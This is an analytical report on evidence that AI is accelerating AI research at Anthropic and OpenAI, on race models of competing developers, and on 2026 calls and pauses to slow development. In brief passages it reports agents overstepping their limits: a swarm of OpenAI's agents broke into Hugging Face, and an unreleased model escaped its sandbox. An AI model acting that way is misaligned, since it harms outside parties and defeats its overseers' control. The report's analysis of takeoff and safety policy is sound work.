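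A doubling is also harder than it sounds, because ideas get harder to find. A rough calculation suggests how much harder.

- Assume that better software and more compute each used to supply half of Anthropic's progress, and that compute has kept growing at its old rate. For overall progress to double, software progress must have tripled.
- If software efficiency used to triple every year, three years' worth in one year is a 27-fold gain.
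- If the returns to software research, r, are 1 and no effort goes to waste, finding ideas is now 27 times as hard. Working at three times the old pace then takes 81 times as much research effort as a year earlier.
- The usual yearly growth in staff and experiments supplies a factor of 3. AI and any other new causes must supply the remaining 27.

The table repeats the calculation for the range of speed-ups that METR considers plausible.

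| Overall pace compared with before | Pace of software progress | Extra research effort needed if r = 1 | Extra research effort needed if r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 3 times | 2 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 27 times | 9 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 405 times | 45 times |

With r at 1, doubling the pace takes more extra effort than even Anthropic's staff say they get from AI, which is a factor of about 12. One explanation is that r is well above 1, which would make a software intelligence explosion more likely. Another is that the true speed-up is closer to 1.3. A third is that something besides research effort raised the scores, such as training aimed at the kinds of task in the index. The published evidence can't show which explanation is right, but a doubled pace combined with low returns to research looks unlikely.

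Even a genuine doubling would not show that the loop can sustain itself, because AI companies have kept adding staff and chips.

METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It said it was not confident in this conclusion and had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as more information arrived. Even if correct, the conclusion is weak evidence for or against a hard takeoff, because a modest increase in research labour has much the same effect whether the eventual ceiling is low or there is no ceiling. A company working at twice its old pace might therefore see no sign of a limit that would stop it at five times the old pace.

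The technology writer Ramez Naam argued against an explosion in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026). He estimated that the feedback from AI to AI research was five to ten times too weak to cause one, and he interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks as showing no upward trend.

His estimate can be compared with Cunningham and colleagues' threshold for a self-sustaining loop, which is about 15% more research effort per point on the Epoch index. A loop five to ten times weaker than that would add 1.5% to 3% per point. Compounded over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, that would make research only about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive.

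If Anthropic's progress doubled, mostly because of AI, Naam's figures look too low. He also had no access to the unreleased models behind METR's estimate. But a true speed-up of 1.3 would be compatible with his figures, and METR examined only Anthropic, not OpenAI. His conclusion could also hold even if his figures are too low, since a loop half as strong as it needs to be to sustain itself would still fade without new staff and chips.

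### The companies' own figures

Anthropic had already estimated its speed-up in a risk report in August. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was a factor just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up factor of 1.97.

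The difference between 1.97 and "not yet 2" matters for a company that has promised to act at certain thresholds, even though it is trivial as a measurement. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes their verdict that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

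Anthropic also publishes the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. This share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the figure depends on Claude's assessment of its own contribution.

This share is too small to explain a doubled pace by itself. If Claude did 26% of the work without any human help, people would need only 74% as much time as before, and research would go about 1.35 times as fast. Most of a doubling would have to come from Claude helping people with work they still lead. Anthropic's staff likewise told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, with some signs that fully autonomous work will soon contribute more.

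Projections from the index depend heavily on the assumed curve. If the share keeps rising by 25 percentage points every six months, it reaches about half in February 2027 and three quarters that August. If it follows an S-shaped curve, as many technologies do, the ratio of converted to unconverted work grows by a constant factor and the share reaches about 92% in February 2027. Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, expects Claude to be leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and thinks nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year. None of these extrapolations allows for the possibility that Claude has taken over the easiest work first.

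Counts of code are more objective but harder to interpret. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this increase means coding agents have more than doubled each researcher's total output. Some of his colleagues disagree.

The argument depends on how much of the job is coding. In a simple model, research output is the amount of code raised to the power *s*, times everything else raised to the power 1 − *s*, where *s* is coding's share of the job. With eight times the code and everything else unchanged, output is multiplied by 8^s. It doubles if coding is a third of the job but grows only 1.7-fold if coding is a quarter. Kwa also assumes that a line of code is as useful and as concise as it was before 2025. If AI takes two lines to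 do what a person did in one, the true increase in code is fourfold, and output grows 1.6-fold when coding is a third of the job.

OpenAI has published less about its overall pace. On 6 September 2026 it announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. The agents needed some human intervention in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully, according to the technology site Help Net Security. OpenAI next aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and says it is "making strong progress", according to The Indian Express.

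Revenue provides a check based on what customers pay rather than on the companies' own ratings. Benjamin Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. He points out that OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so growth in the total speeds up as Anthropic's share of it rises. For example, if one company starts with $90 of revenue and triples it each year, while another starts with $10 and grows tenfold each year, their combined revenue grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third, even though neither company's growth rate changes.

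### Why employees' estimates are too high

The largest reported productivity gains come from employees' own estimates. In informal polls on Slack, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. According to The Indian Express, that was double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the whole company's.

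Redwood Research tested the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff were then reporting by asking whether the company would be just as happy to give up AI entirely if every technical employee could instead do four hours of work in each hour. The extra hours would apply to meetings, thinking and writing as well as code. Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that AI was worth that much to Anthropic.

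People can report a large gain honestly and still fail this test. Suppose an engineer uses AI to build ten small data displays in a day, when each would once have taken a day. She may call that a tenfold gain. But without AI she would have built only the two that mattered, which would have taken two days, so the AI saved one day of work, not nine. Employees are also likely to remember the tasks that went very well, and may not count the time they spent checking output or restarting an agent that went wrong.

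A randomised trial avoids most of these problems by randomly assigning tasks to be done with or without AI. METR ran one with experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025. The developers took about 20% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools of early 2025 are long out of date, so the slowdown has little bearing on 2026. The tendency to overestimate how much AI speeds up work is more likely to have lasted.

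In August 2025 METR began a second trial with more developers and newer tools. METR (2026) does not trust the results, because many developers declined to take part rather than do any of their work without AI. Those who gained most from AI were therefore the most likely to stay away. If AI makes half of all developers three times as fast and the other half 10% faster, but only the second half take part, the trial will find a gain of 10%. The AI Futures Project reports that the trial estimated a speed-up factor of 1.04 to 1.2, which it treats as roughly a lower bound.

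Workers surveyed outside the AI companies claim smaller gains. METR's *Featured Research* includes a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, whose median answer was that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, though METR doubted even that figure. Anthropic's staff probably gain more than most people because they have better models and their work is well suited to AI, but there is no trial of their productivity to compare with the polls.

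In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a staff survey, citing the small sample, the coarse questions and how the company framed them. It also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility of a large speed-up before AI could fully automate research. By November, METR believed it had found such a speed-up.

### The redactions

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report. According to thezvi, METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say which ones depended on redacted material. METR acknowledged that the redactions leave the public relying on its judgement more than is ideal.

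Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was helping. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against its safety policy.

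Brinsa objects that the public "got the verdict without the evidence". thezvi accepts the redactions as a condition of access, but wants Congress to see the full report and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. He also thinks METR is hinting that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. He may be reading too much into METR's words, because METR says that much of the hidden material has several plausible interpretations and that its own staff disagreed about it.

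McCandlish's reason for secrecy is plausible, since a rival could copy a method that had doubled Anthropic's pace. But the same redactions prevent anyone from checking whether the bottlenecks are absent, which is the part of the report that matters most for takeoff. KSL notes that Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and investors may like a company that is getting faster. METR takes no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. A government assessor could see the same evidence without giving the company a veto over publication.

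### Forecasts in late 2026

Ajeya Cotra of METR, commenting on her colleagues' report, wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own policy. thezvi calculates that events are several months ahead of the scenario *AI 2027*, and that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He also notes that the result far exceeded some informed expectations, such as those of Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

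Before METR's report came out, the AI Futures Project published a simple model for forecasting when AI will automate coding. The model shows why the current speed-up matters so much to such forecasts. It assumes that the gain from AI, measured as the speed-up minus one, grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the current speed-up in coding was 2, a gain of 1. If the gain doubled every six months, the speed-up would go from 2 to 3, 5, 9 and 17 in two years. Starting from the second trial's lowest figure, 1.04, it would take more than two years to reach 2. METR's report makes that low starting point hard to believe, because a company whose overall progress has doubled, mostly thanks to AI, must be getting much more than a 4% speed-up from it in coding.

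The Forecasting Research Institute's panel forecast much slower progress. The institute surveyed experts in April and May 2026, and their median answer was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that human-level AI exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good record of predictions) in 2047. These answers predate METR's report by half a year, and the institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

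The panel was also forecasting a harder milestone. Its definition requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, whereas Todd and thezvi are forecasting the automation of AI research. Claude could be running nearly all of Anthropic's research in 2028 and still not meet the panel's definition years later, if it were still worse than a 90th-percentile diplomat or head teacher.

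## Why competing developers might skip caution

A developer whose research is speeding up can use the extra speed to get ahead of its rivals, or give up some of it to test its models and learn how to control them. Competition favours getting ahead, because a developer bears the full cost of its own delay but only part of the harm it risks. Suppose an extra month of testing would cost a company worth $1 trillion about $2 billion in lost business, and would lower the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The testing would be worth $10 billion to the world but only $1 billion to the company's shareholders, who can lose no more than the company's $1 trillion value, so they would do better to skip it. Shareholders would have a stronger reason for caution if the disaster might kill them, but they would still be leaving other people's deaths out of the calculation.

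A fast takeoff adds to the pressure because it makes a small lead matter more. If software efficiency doubles once a year, a developer three months ahead has software about 19% more efficient than its nearest rival's. If it doubles every month, the same lead makes the software eight times as efficient. In a close race, a developer that expects a hard takeoff therefore has more to lose by delaying a few weeks for testing.

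### A race between teams of different skill

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built a small mathematical model of such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a skill *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winning team's safety level, and otherwise works.

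A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its hostility towards rivals. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's skill, and call the difference between them Δ. If the stronger team chooses safety *s*, the weaker one can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to it. Letting the stronger team win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), which is the chance that the rival's AI works multiplied by the value of a rival's success. The weaker team is indifferent when the two are equal:

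s − Δ = s(1 − e), so s = Δ / e

This is the safest the stronger team can be without tempting the weaker one to undercut it, up to the maximum of 1. With a difference in skill of 0.2 and full hostility, the winner's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. Halving the hostility doubles the winner's safety and lowers the chance of disaster to 60%. The average difference in skill between two teams is μ/3, so the overall chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(3*e*) if μ is no larger than *e*.

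When neither team knows anybody's skill, including its own, a team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Taking a win from its rival is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*), or *se*. But the team also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the half of cases that it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/μ = 1/2, so both teams choose *s* = μ/(2*e*). If each team knows only its own skill *x*, similar reasoning gives *s* = *x*/(1 + *e*), again up to a maximum of 1.

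The table shows the chance of disaster in several versions of the race.

| Teams | Hostility *e* | Range of skill μ | Teams know no one's skill | Each team knows its own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More teams usually raise the risk. When teams know everyone's skill, a larger field leaves a smaller gap between the best two, so the leader can't be as cautious without losing its lead. When teams know no one's skill, each team in a larger field is less likely to win and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness, while the benefit of cutting corners stays the same. Hostility between teams raises the risk because it makes losing worse. A wider range of skill lowers it, since cutting corners then rarely changes who wins.

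Ignorance is safest because a team that doesn't know where it stands has to consider that it might be well ahead and have a success to protect. Weak teams gamble once they know their own skill, and if everyone's skill is known, any two teams that are close together have reason to undercut each other on safety. But more knowledge doesn't always raise the risk. With two teams, hostility of 0.5 and μ at 1, the risk is lower if the teams know everyone's skill than if each knows only its own. More teams can also lower the risk if each knows only its own skill and skill varies widely. With hostility at 0.5 and μ at 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because a weak team that gambles is then less likely to win.

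The model fits a hard takeoff better than a soft one, because it assumes one race with one winner. In a soft takeoff, developers would release many systems over many years, and a customer unhappy with one could switch to a competitor's. Some precautions also make a product more useful, whereas in the model every precaution slows the developer down.

### Later models

Knowing how a rival is doing can also reduce competition. In a model by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, 2023), states compete less when they discover they are far apart and harder when they discover they are close. The formula *s* = Δ/*e* shows both effects. With full hostility, a skill difference of 0.9 gives a safety level of 0.9, and a difference of 0.1 gives only 0.1. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead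 greatly increases the chance of victory. A small lead would have that effect in a hard takeoff.

Helping the weaker competitor can sometimes reduce the danger. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a strategic model from the research centre GovAI, a moderately hostile or less capable competitor that is behind will hold off using a risky technology. A very hostile competitor close behind the leader may neglect safety, and the shared risk can then fall if that competitor catches up.

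In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan models three laboratories that each choose how much of their compute to spend on making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any of them ruins all three, and a laboratory that finishes earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize. If they race, takeoff in the model lasts 18 months and ends in catastrophe 75% of the time. If all three instead follow one rule chosen to maximise their combined payoff, takeoff lasts 69 months and the risk of catastrophe is 4.1%.

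At racing speed, delaying another month would reduce the cumulative hazard (roughly, the sum of the monthly chances of catastrophe) by 8.3 percentage points. The laboratories are only slightly impatient, so if there were no prize and each laboratory counted all the danger it created, a reduction of 0.25 points would justify a month's delay. Because each laboratory counts only its own third of the danger, it would need a reduction of 0.75 points. That is still far less than 8.3, so Gan concludes that the prize explains most of the haste.

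This conclusion follows partly from how Gan set up the model. He assumed that the laboratories spend half their compute on capability research, then made the prize strong enough to explain that choice. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan treats them as illustrations, not estimates. When he lowers the risk at full speed to 25%, the share of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule that is due to the prize falls from 65% to 44%, averaged over the order in which he removes the two causes. For takeoffs shorter than about 13 months, no prize makes the laboratories choose the assumed speed, so the model is least informative about the hardest takeoffs.

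The benefit of slowing down also depends on people using the extra months to learn about safety. If they learned nothing, and the danger came only from having powerful systems in use, delay would add months of exposure and make catastrophe more likely.

### When racing is irrational

A country that fears losing control of its own AI might not want to race even if it could win. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the usual assumptions behind an American race to superintelligence also make the race self-defeating. Those assumptions are that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. If so, a rival about to lose the race might start a war to avoid losing, and the winner might lose control of a system powerful enough to defeat any army. The two also argue that a race would endanger liberal democracy.

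They therefore call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer to hold back if it could be sure the other would too, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

The difference can depend on how likely a country thinks disaster is when only one country races. Suppose a country values winning at 1, a disaster at 0, a rival's victory at 0.1 and mutual restraint at 0.8. If both race, each is equally likely to finish first, and the chance of disaster is 50%. The table compares two beliefs about the chance of disaster when only one races.

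| This country | Its rival | Value if racing alone has a 10% risk of disaster | Value if the risk is 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Races | Holds back | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Holds back | Races | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Races | Races | 0.28 | 0.28 |

At a 10% risk, the country does better by racing whatever its rival does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. At 40%, it prefers to hold back as long as its rival does. Its preference changes at 20%, so two governments with the same goals could be playing different games because they disagree about the risk. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, likewise argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

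This argument is weak because it requires everyone who can build the system to be afraid of it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on human-level AI in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of those programmes probably can't afford to compete at the frontier, but one serious contender who put the risk at 10% would be enough to start the others racing.

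People also race for reasons that a payoff table leaves out. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Unsafe choices immediately brought faster progress and more money, but they also added to a risk that was capped at 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Willingness to take risks did not fully explain who chose unsafe development. Early habits, the opponent's choices and fear of falling behind also mattered. The experiment suggests that some people would cut corners even when they would suffer for it themselves. It doesn't test whether people care less about harm to others, because the participants bore their own risk.

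### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it removed that pledge from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to what Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts, which is that the leading team is safer the further it is ahead of the second team.

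The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had a similar exception, which allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to acknowledge any change publicly. It has since announced a rewrite of its safety rules, according to Axios, so the exception may not last.

Such clauses are arguably honest, because a company might not keep an unconditional promise that would put it out of business. A company willing to hold back if its rivals do also has good reason to say so. But if three developers each have such an exception, one careless release by any of them can free the other two from their commitments.

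President Trump said in late September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News). In *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Huamani and Chan (2026) list his opposition, global competition and the pursuit of profit as obstacles to a coordinated slowdown. When they wrote, Anthropic was heading towards a very large stock-market listing, while OpenAI had put off its own for the year to continue its safety work.

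### Calls to slow down together

Many people inside the companies want the race to slow down. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The statement asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research. The number of signatories later passed 1,200, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026).

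The signatories are a small and self-selected part of the workforce. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi, 2026) reproduces a count that puts them at 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, using LinkedIn for the size of each company. thezvi adds that a much larger share of the best-known researchers signed.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also began talking about slowing down that month, after a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes him as saying that developers "may have to pace the rate of AI development" so society has time to prepare.

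On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that in 2023 he had seen little point in slowing down, because researchers could not learn much about controlling powerful models from the weak ones available then. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because of the Hugging Face attack. He now thought even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk.

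Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

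They repeated the message on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits on recursive self-improvement. His suggestions included a pause of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a new model to build the next, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. The same day, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed limiting how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence and requiring developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each new threshold of capability.

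Trump's September summit with Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, produced a plan for a hotline on AI incidents and further talks. That month, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and audits.

| Step | What it does | Who is bound |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' statement, July 2026 | Asks the US government to help develop tools for pacing | No one |
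| Embedded evaluators, September 2026 | Gives outsiders access to Anthropic and OpenAI | Each company, by its own promise |
| US–China hotline and talks, September 2026 | Lets the two governments report incidents and discuss AI | Neither has to slow down |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Commits six companies to controls and audits | The signatories, but with no penalties |
| Amodei's proposed law, November 2026 | Would limit the pace of AI development | Every frontier developer, if Congress passed it |

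None of these steps legally requires anyone to slow down. Gan points out that the accord doesn't limit speed either, so each signatory gains as much from going faster as it did before. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi writes that even the promise about evaluators has proved hard to keep in full, because companies also want to protect their trade secrets.

The calls for pacing are weaker evidence against the race argument than they seem, because a developer caught in a prisoner's dilemma should want a rule that binds everyone and should keep racing until it gets one. The employees' statement describes "intense competitive pressure" on each company and country not to slow down alone. Better evidence would be a company that gave up something valuable while its rivals continued. OpenAI claims to have done this in September, when it paused training and evaluation of its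 most capable models "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic postponed work on its next model in the autumn. So developers sometimes hold back without a common rule. But OpenAI's pause followed incidents involving its own agents, and a company has selfish reasons to prevent accidents that everyone would blame on it.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, has a less flattering explanation. Ya Libnan quotes him calling Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and small ones can't. An audit costing $50 million would take a thousandth of the revenue of a company that brings in $50 billion, but half the revenue of one that brings in $100 million. A law could avoid much of this disparity by exempting small models, although safety advocates worry about some of those too, because users can download them and remove their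 safeguards. The commercial motive may well be real, but it would explain support for audits better than support for limits on the largest companies' own progress.

### Whether talk of a race creates one

If developers and governments race mainly because they expect others to, persuading them that a race is under way could start one. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology executives promoted the idea. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, attended Trump's inauguration in January 2025 and the next day took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that "America Must Win the AI War". The investor Marc Andreessen had already used the Chinese threat to argue against AI safety regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that policymakers around the world have removed safeguards because they fear a rival's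 dominance and believe that deregulation will make them secure.

Under the payoffs in the table, such talk changes nothing if the country thinks racing alone carries a 10% risk, because it races whatever it believes about its rival. If it thinks the risk is 40%, it races only when it believes its rival is more than about 48% likely to race. A campaign that raised this estimate from 40% to 60% would lead a cautious country to race, and the rival could then cite that change as proof that its own worries had been justified.

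According to an article in Lawfare, the race metaphor is misleading because AI development has no finish line and the leader's progress often helps its followers catch up. Google published the transformer in 2017, for example, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. If ideas spread this easily, a leader gains less from hurrying than it thinks, and slowing down would also slow the rivals who learn from it. In an extreme case of Gan's model, every laboratory publishes its findings immediately, so none can get ahead and all slow to the pace they would have chosen together. How far this applies to takeoff depends on how fast ideas spread. OpenAI took years to overtake Google, and in a takeoff lasting six months a follower might not have time to learn from the leader.

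Companies compete for customers and governments want military power, and this competition would continue even if people stopped talking about it. But wanting to stay ahead is very different from refusing every precaution. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from an American advantage in compute of about ten to one and estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would affect the race by perhaps 1% to 2%. That estimate doesn't cover a long pause by the United States alone, which few advocates want.

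### The argument against pausing alone

A developer that stops alone may let a less careful one take the lead. Anthropic has used this argument. According to a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, Anthropic's position is that a pause by one laboratory would accomplish much less than a coordinated one. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In a policy paper about 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and warns against making it easier for China to catch up.

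Amodei also thinks a successful company can make the others safer, which he calls a "race to the top". He asks new employees who chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that leading speeds up the whole field. thezvi objects that Anthropic draws others into a race for speed as well as a race for safety, and that this does more harm than good if even the best current safety practices are inadequate.

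Whether a pause helps depends on how likely the careful developer is to lose its lead and how careless its rival is. Suppose the careful developer has a 20% chance of causing a disaster if it carries on and a 10% chance if it pauses first, while its rival has a 40% chance if it takes the lead. Pausing then lowers the total risk if the chance of losing the lead is below one in three. If the rival's risk is only 25%, that threshold rises to two in three. A company that wants to keep going therefore has a motive to believe its competitors are careless, and OpenAI admits that it makes important safety decisions without knowing what standards the others follow.

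This calculation leaves out how rivals would respond. When one laboratory in Gan's model slows to the pace of the common rule, the others partly slow down too, so the risk falls, though by much less than if the rule bound them all. His laboratories are all equally careful, so the model can't be used to test the fear that a worse one will take over. *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, a LessWrong post, calls Anthropic's reasoning fundamentally wrong because it ignores many other possible effects of a pause. For instance, a company that gave up billions of dollars in revenue might convince legislators of the danger when essays had not. If it failed, it would have less money and influence for its next attempt.

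Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop, despite competition, if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. thezvi replies that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks Anthropic can build it safely or how the company would find out if he were wrong.

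## How much delay caution causes

Thinking about risk slows AI development only if something else has to wait for it. A team that examines a finished model for signs of deception causes no delay if other teams train the next model in the meantime, but every week of examination adds a week to development if the developer won't start the next model until the team reports. Moving computing power from capability research to safety research also slows progress, but doesn't stop it.

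A mandatory review may not delay anything. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) comments on a proposal under which CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, would evaluate frontier models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Even a review that can block a release need not slow takeoff, because the developer may be free to use the unreleased model for its own research. The wait between finishing a model and using it to build the next one matters most for takeoff.

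How much moving compute to safety research slows capability progress depends on where the compute comes from. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) assumes that the speed of capability research is proportional to the square root of its compute. In his example, a laboratory uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety and 45% for customers. Moving ten percentage points from capability research to safety would slow progress by about 11%. Taking them from customers would not slow it, at least until the lost revenue reduced the laboratory's chip purchases.

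### Review time in a fast takeoff

Suppose a developer spends five months on research and training for each model, then one month reviewing it before using it to build the next, so each cycle takes six months. AI then makes research and training ten times as fast, but the review still takes a month. The cycle falls to a month and a half, so progress is four times as fast as before. If the review took only a week, progress would be about 8 times as fast, and without any review it would be 12 times as fast.

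| Speed of research and training | Progress with a one-month review | With a one-week review | With no review |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 1 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 10 times | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| 100 times | 5.7 | 20 | 120 |

Human deliberation therefore slows progress most when takeoff is fast, which is also when a developer gains most by skipping it. Dropping the review would have made progress only 1.2 times as fast before the speed-up, but makes it three times as fast afterwards. If superintelligence were ten cycles away, takeoff would last 15 months with the reviews and five months without them.

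A review of fixed length also limits how much progress can speed up. However fast research becomes, a one-month review keeps progress below six times its old pace. Amodei has suggested that a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next, which would keep progress below about two or three times its old pace.

Developers could reduce the delay by training fewer models and making each one a larger advance, but they would be less able to predict what each new model would do. They could also use AI to do the reviewing. If AI did nine tenths of the month's review ten times as fast, the review would take about six days and progress would be almost nine times as fast. But the result would depend on AI systems judging other AI systems, and people would have less time to think about the findings.

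Work that doesn't need the new model can also continue during a review. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a similar rule, under which companies would have to wait, for example, nine months after a model finished training before using it for AI research. Research would never stop, but it would always rely on older models.

### The pauses of 2026

In 2026, developers stopped some of their work over safety and security concerns. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Axios and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* give the details of that pause. Anthropic described its own pause in an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

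| Pause | What stopped | How long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release; its largest planned run also waited | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August | Safety work, with extra resources |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | 11 days | Security tests |
| Anthropic, August | Outside cybersecurity evaluations and higher-risk reinforcement learning tasks | Several weeks | Other training |

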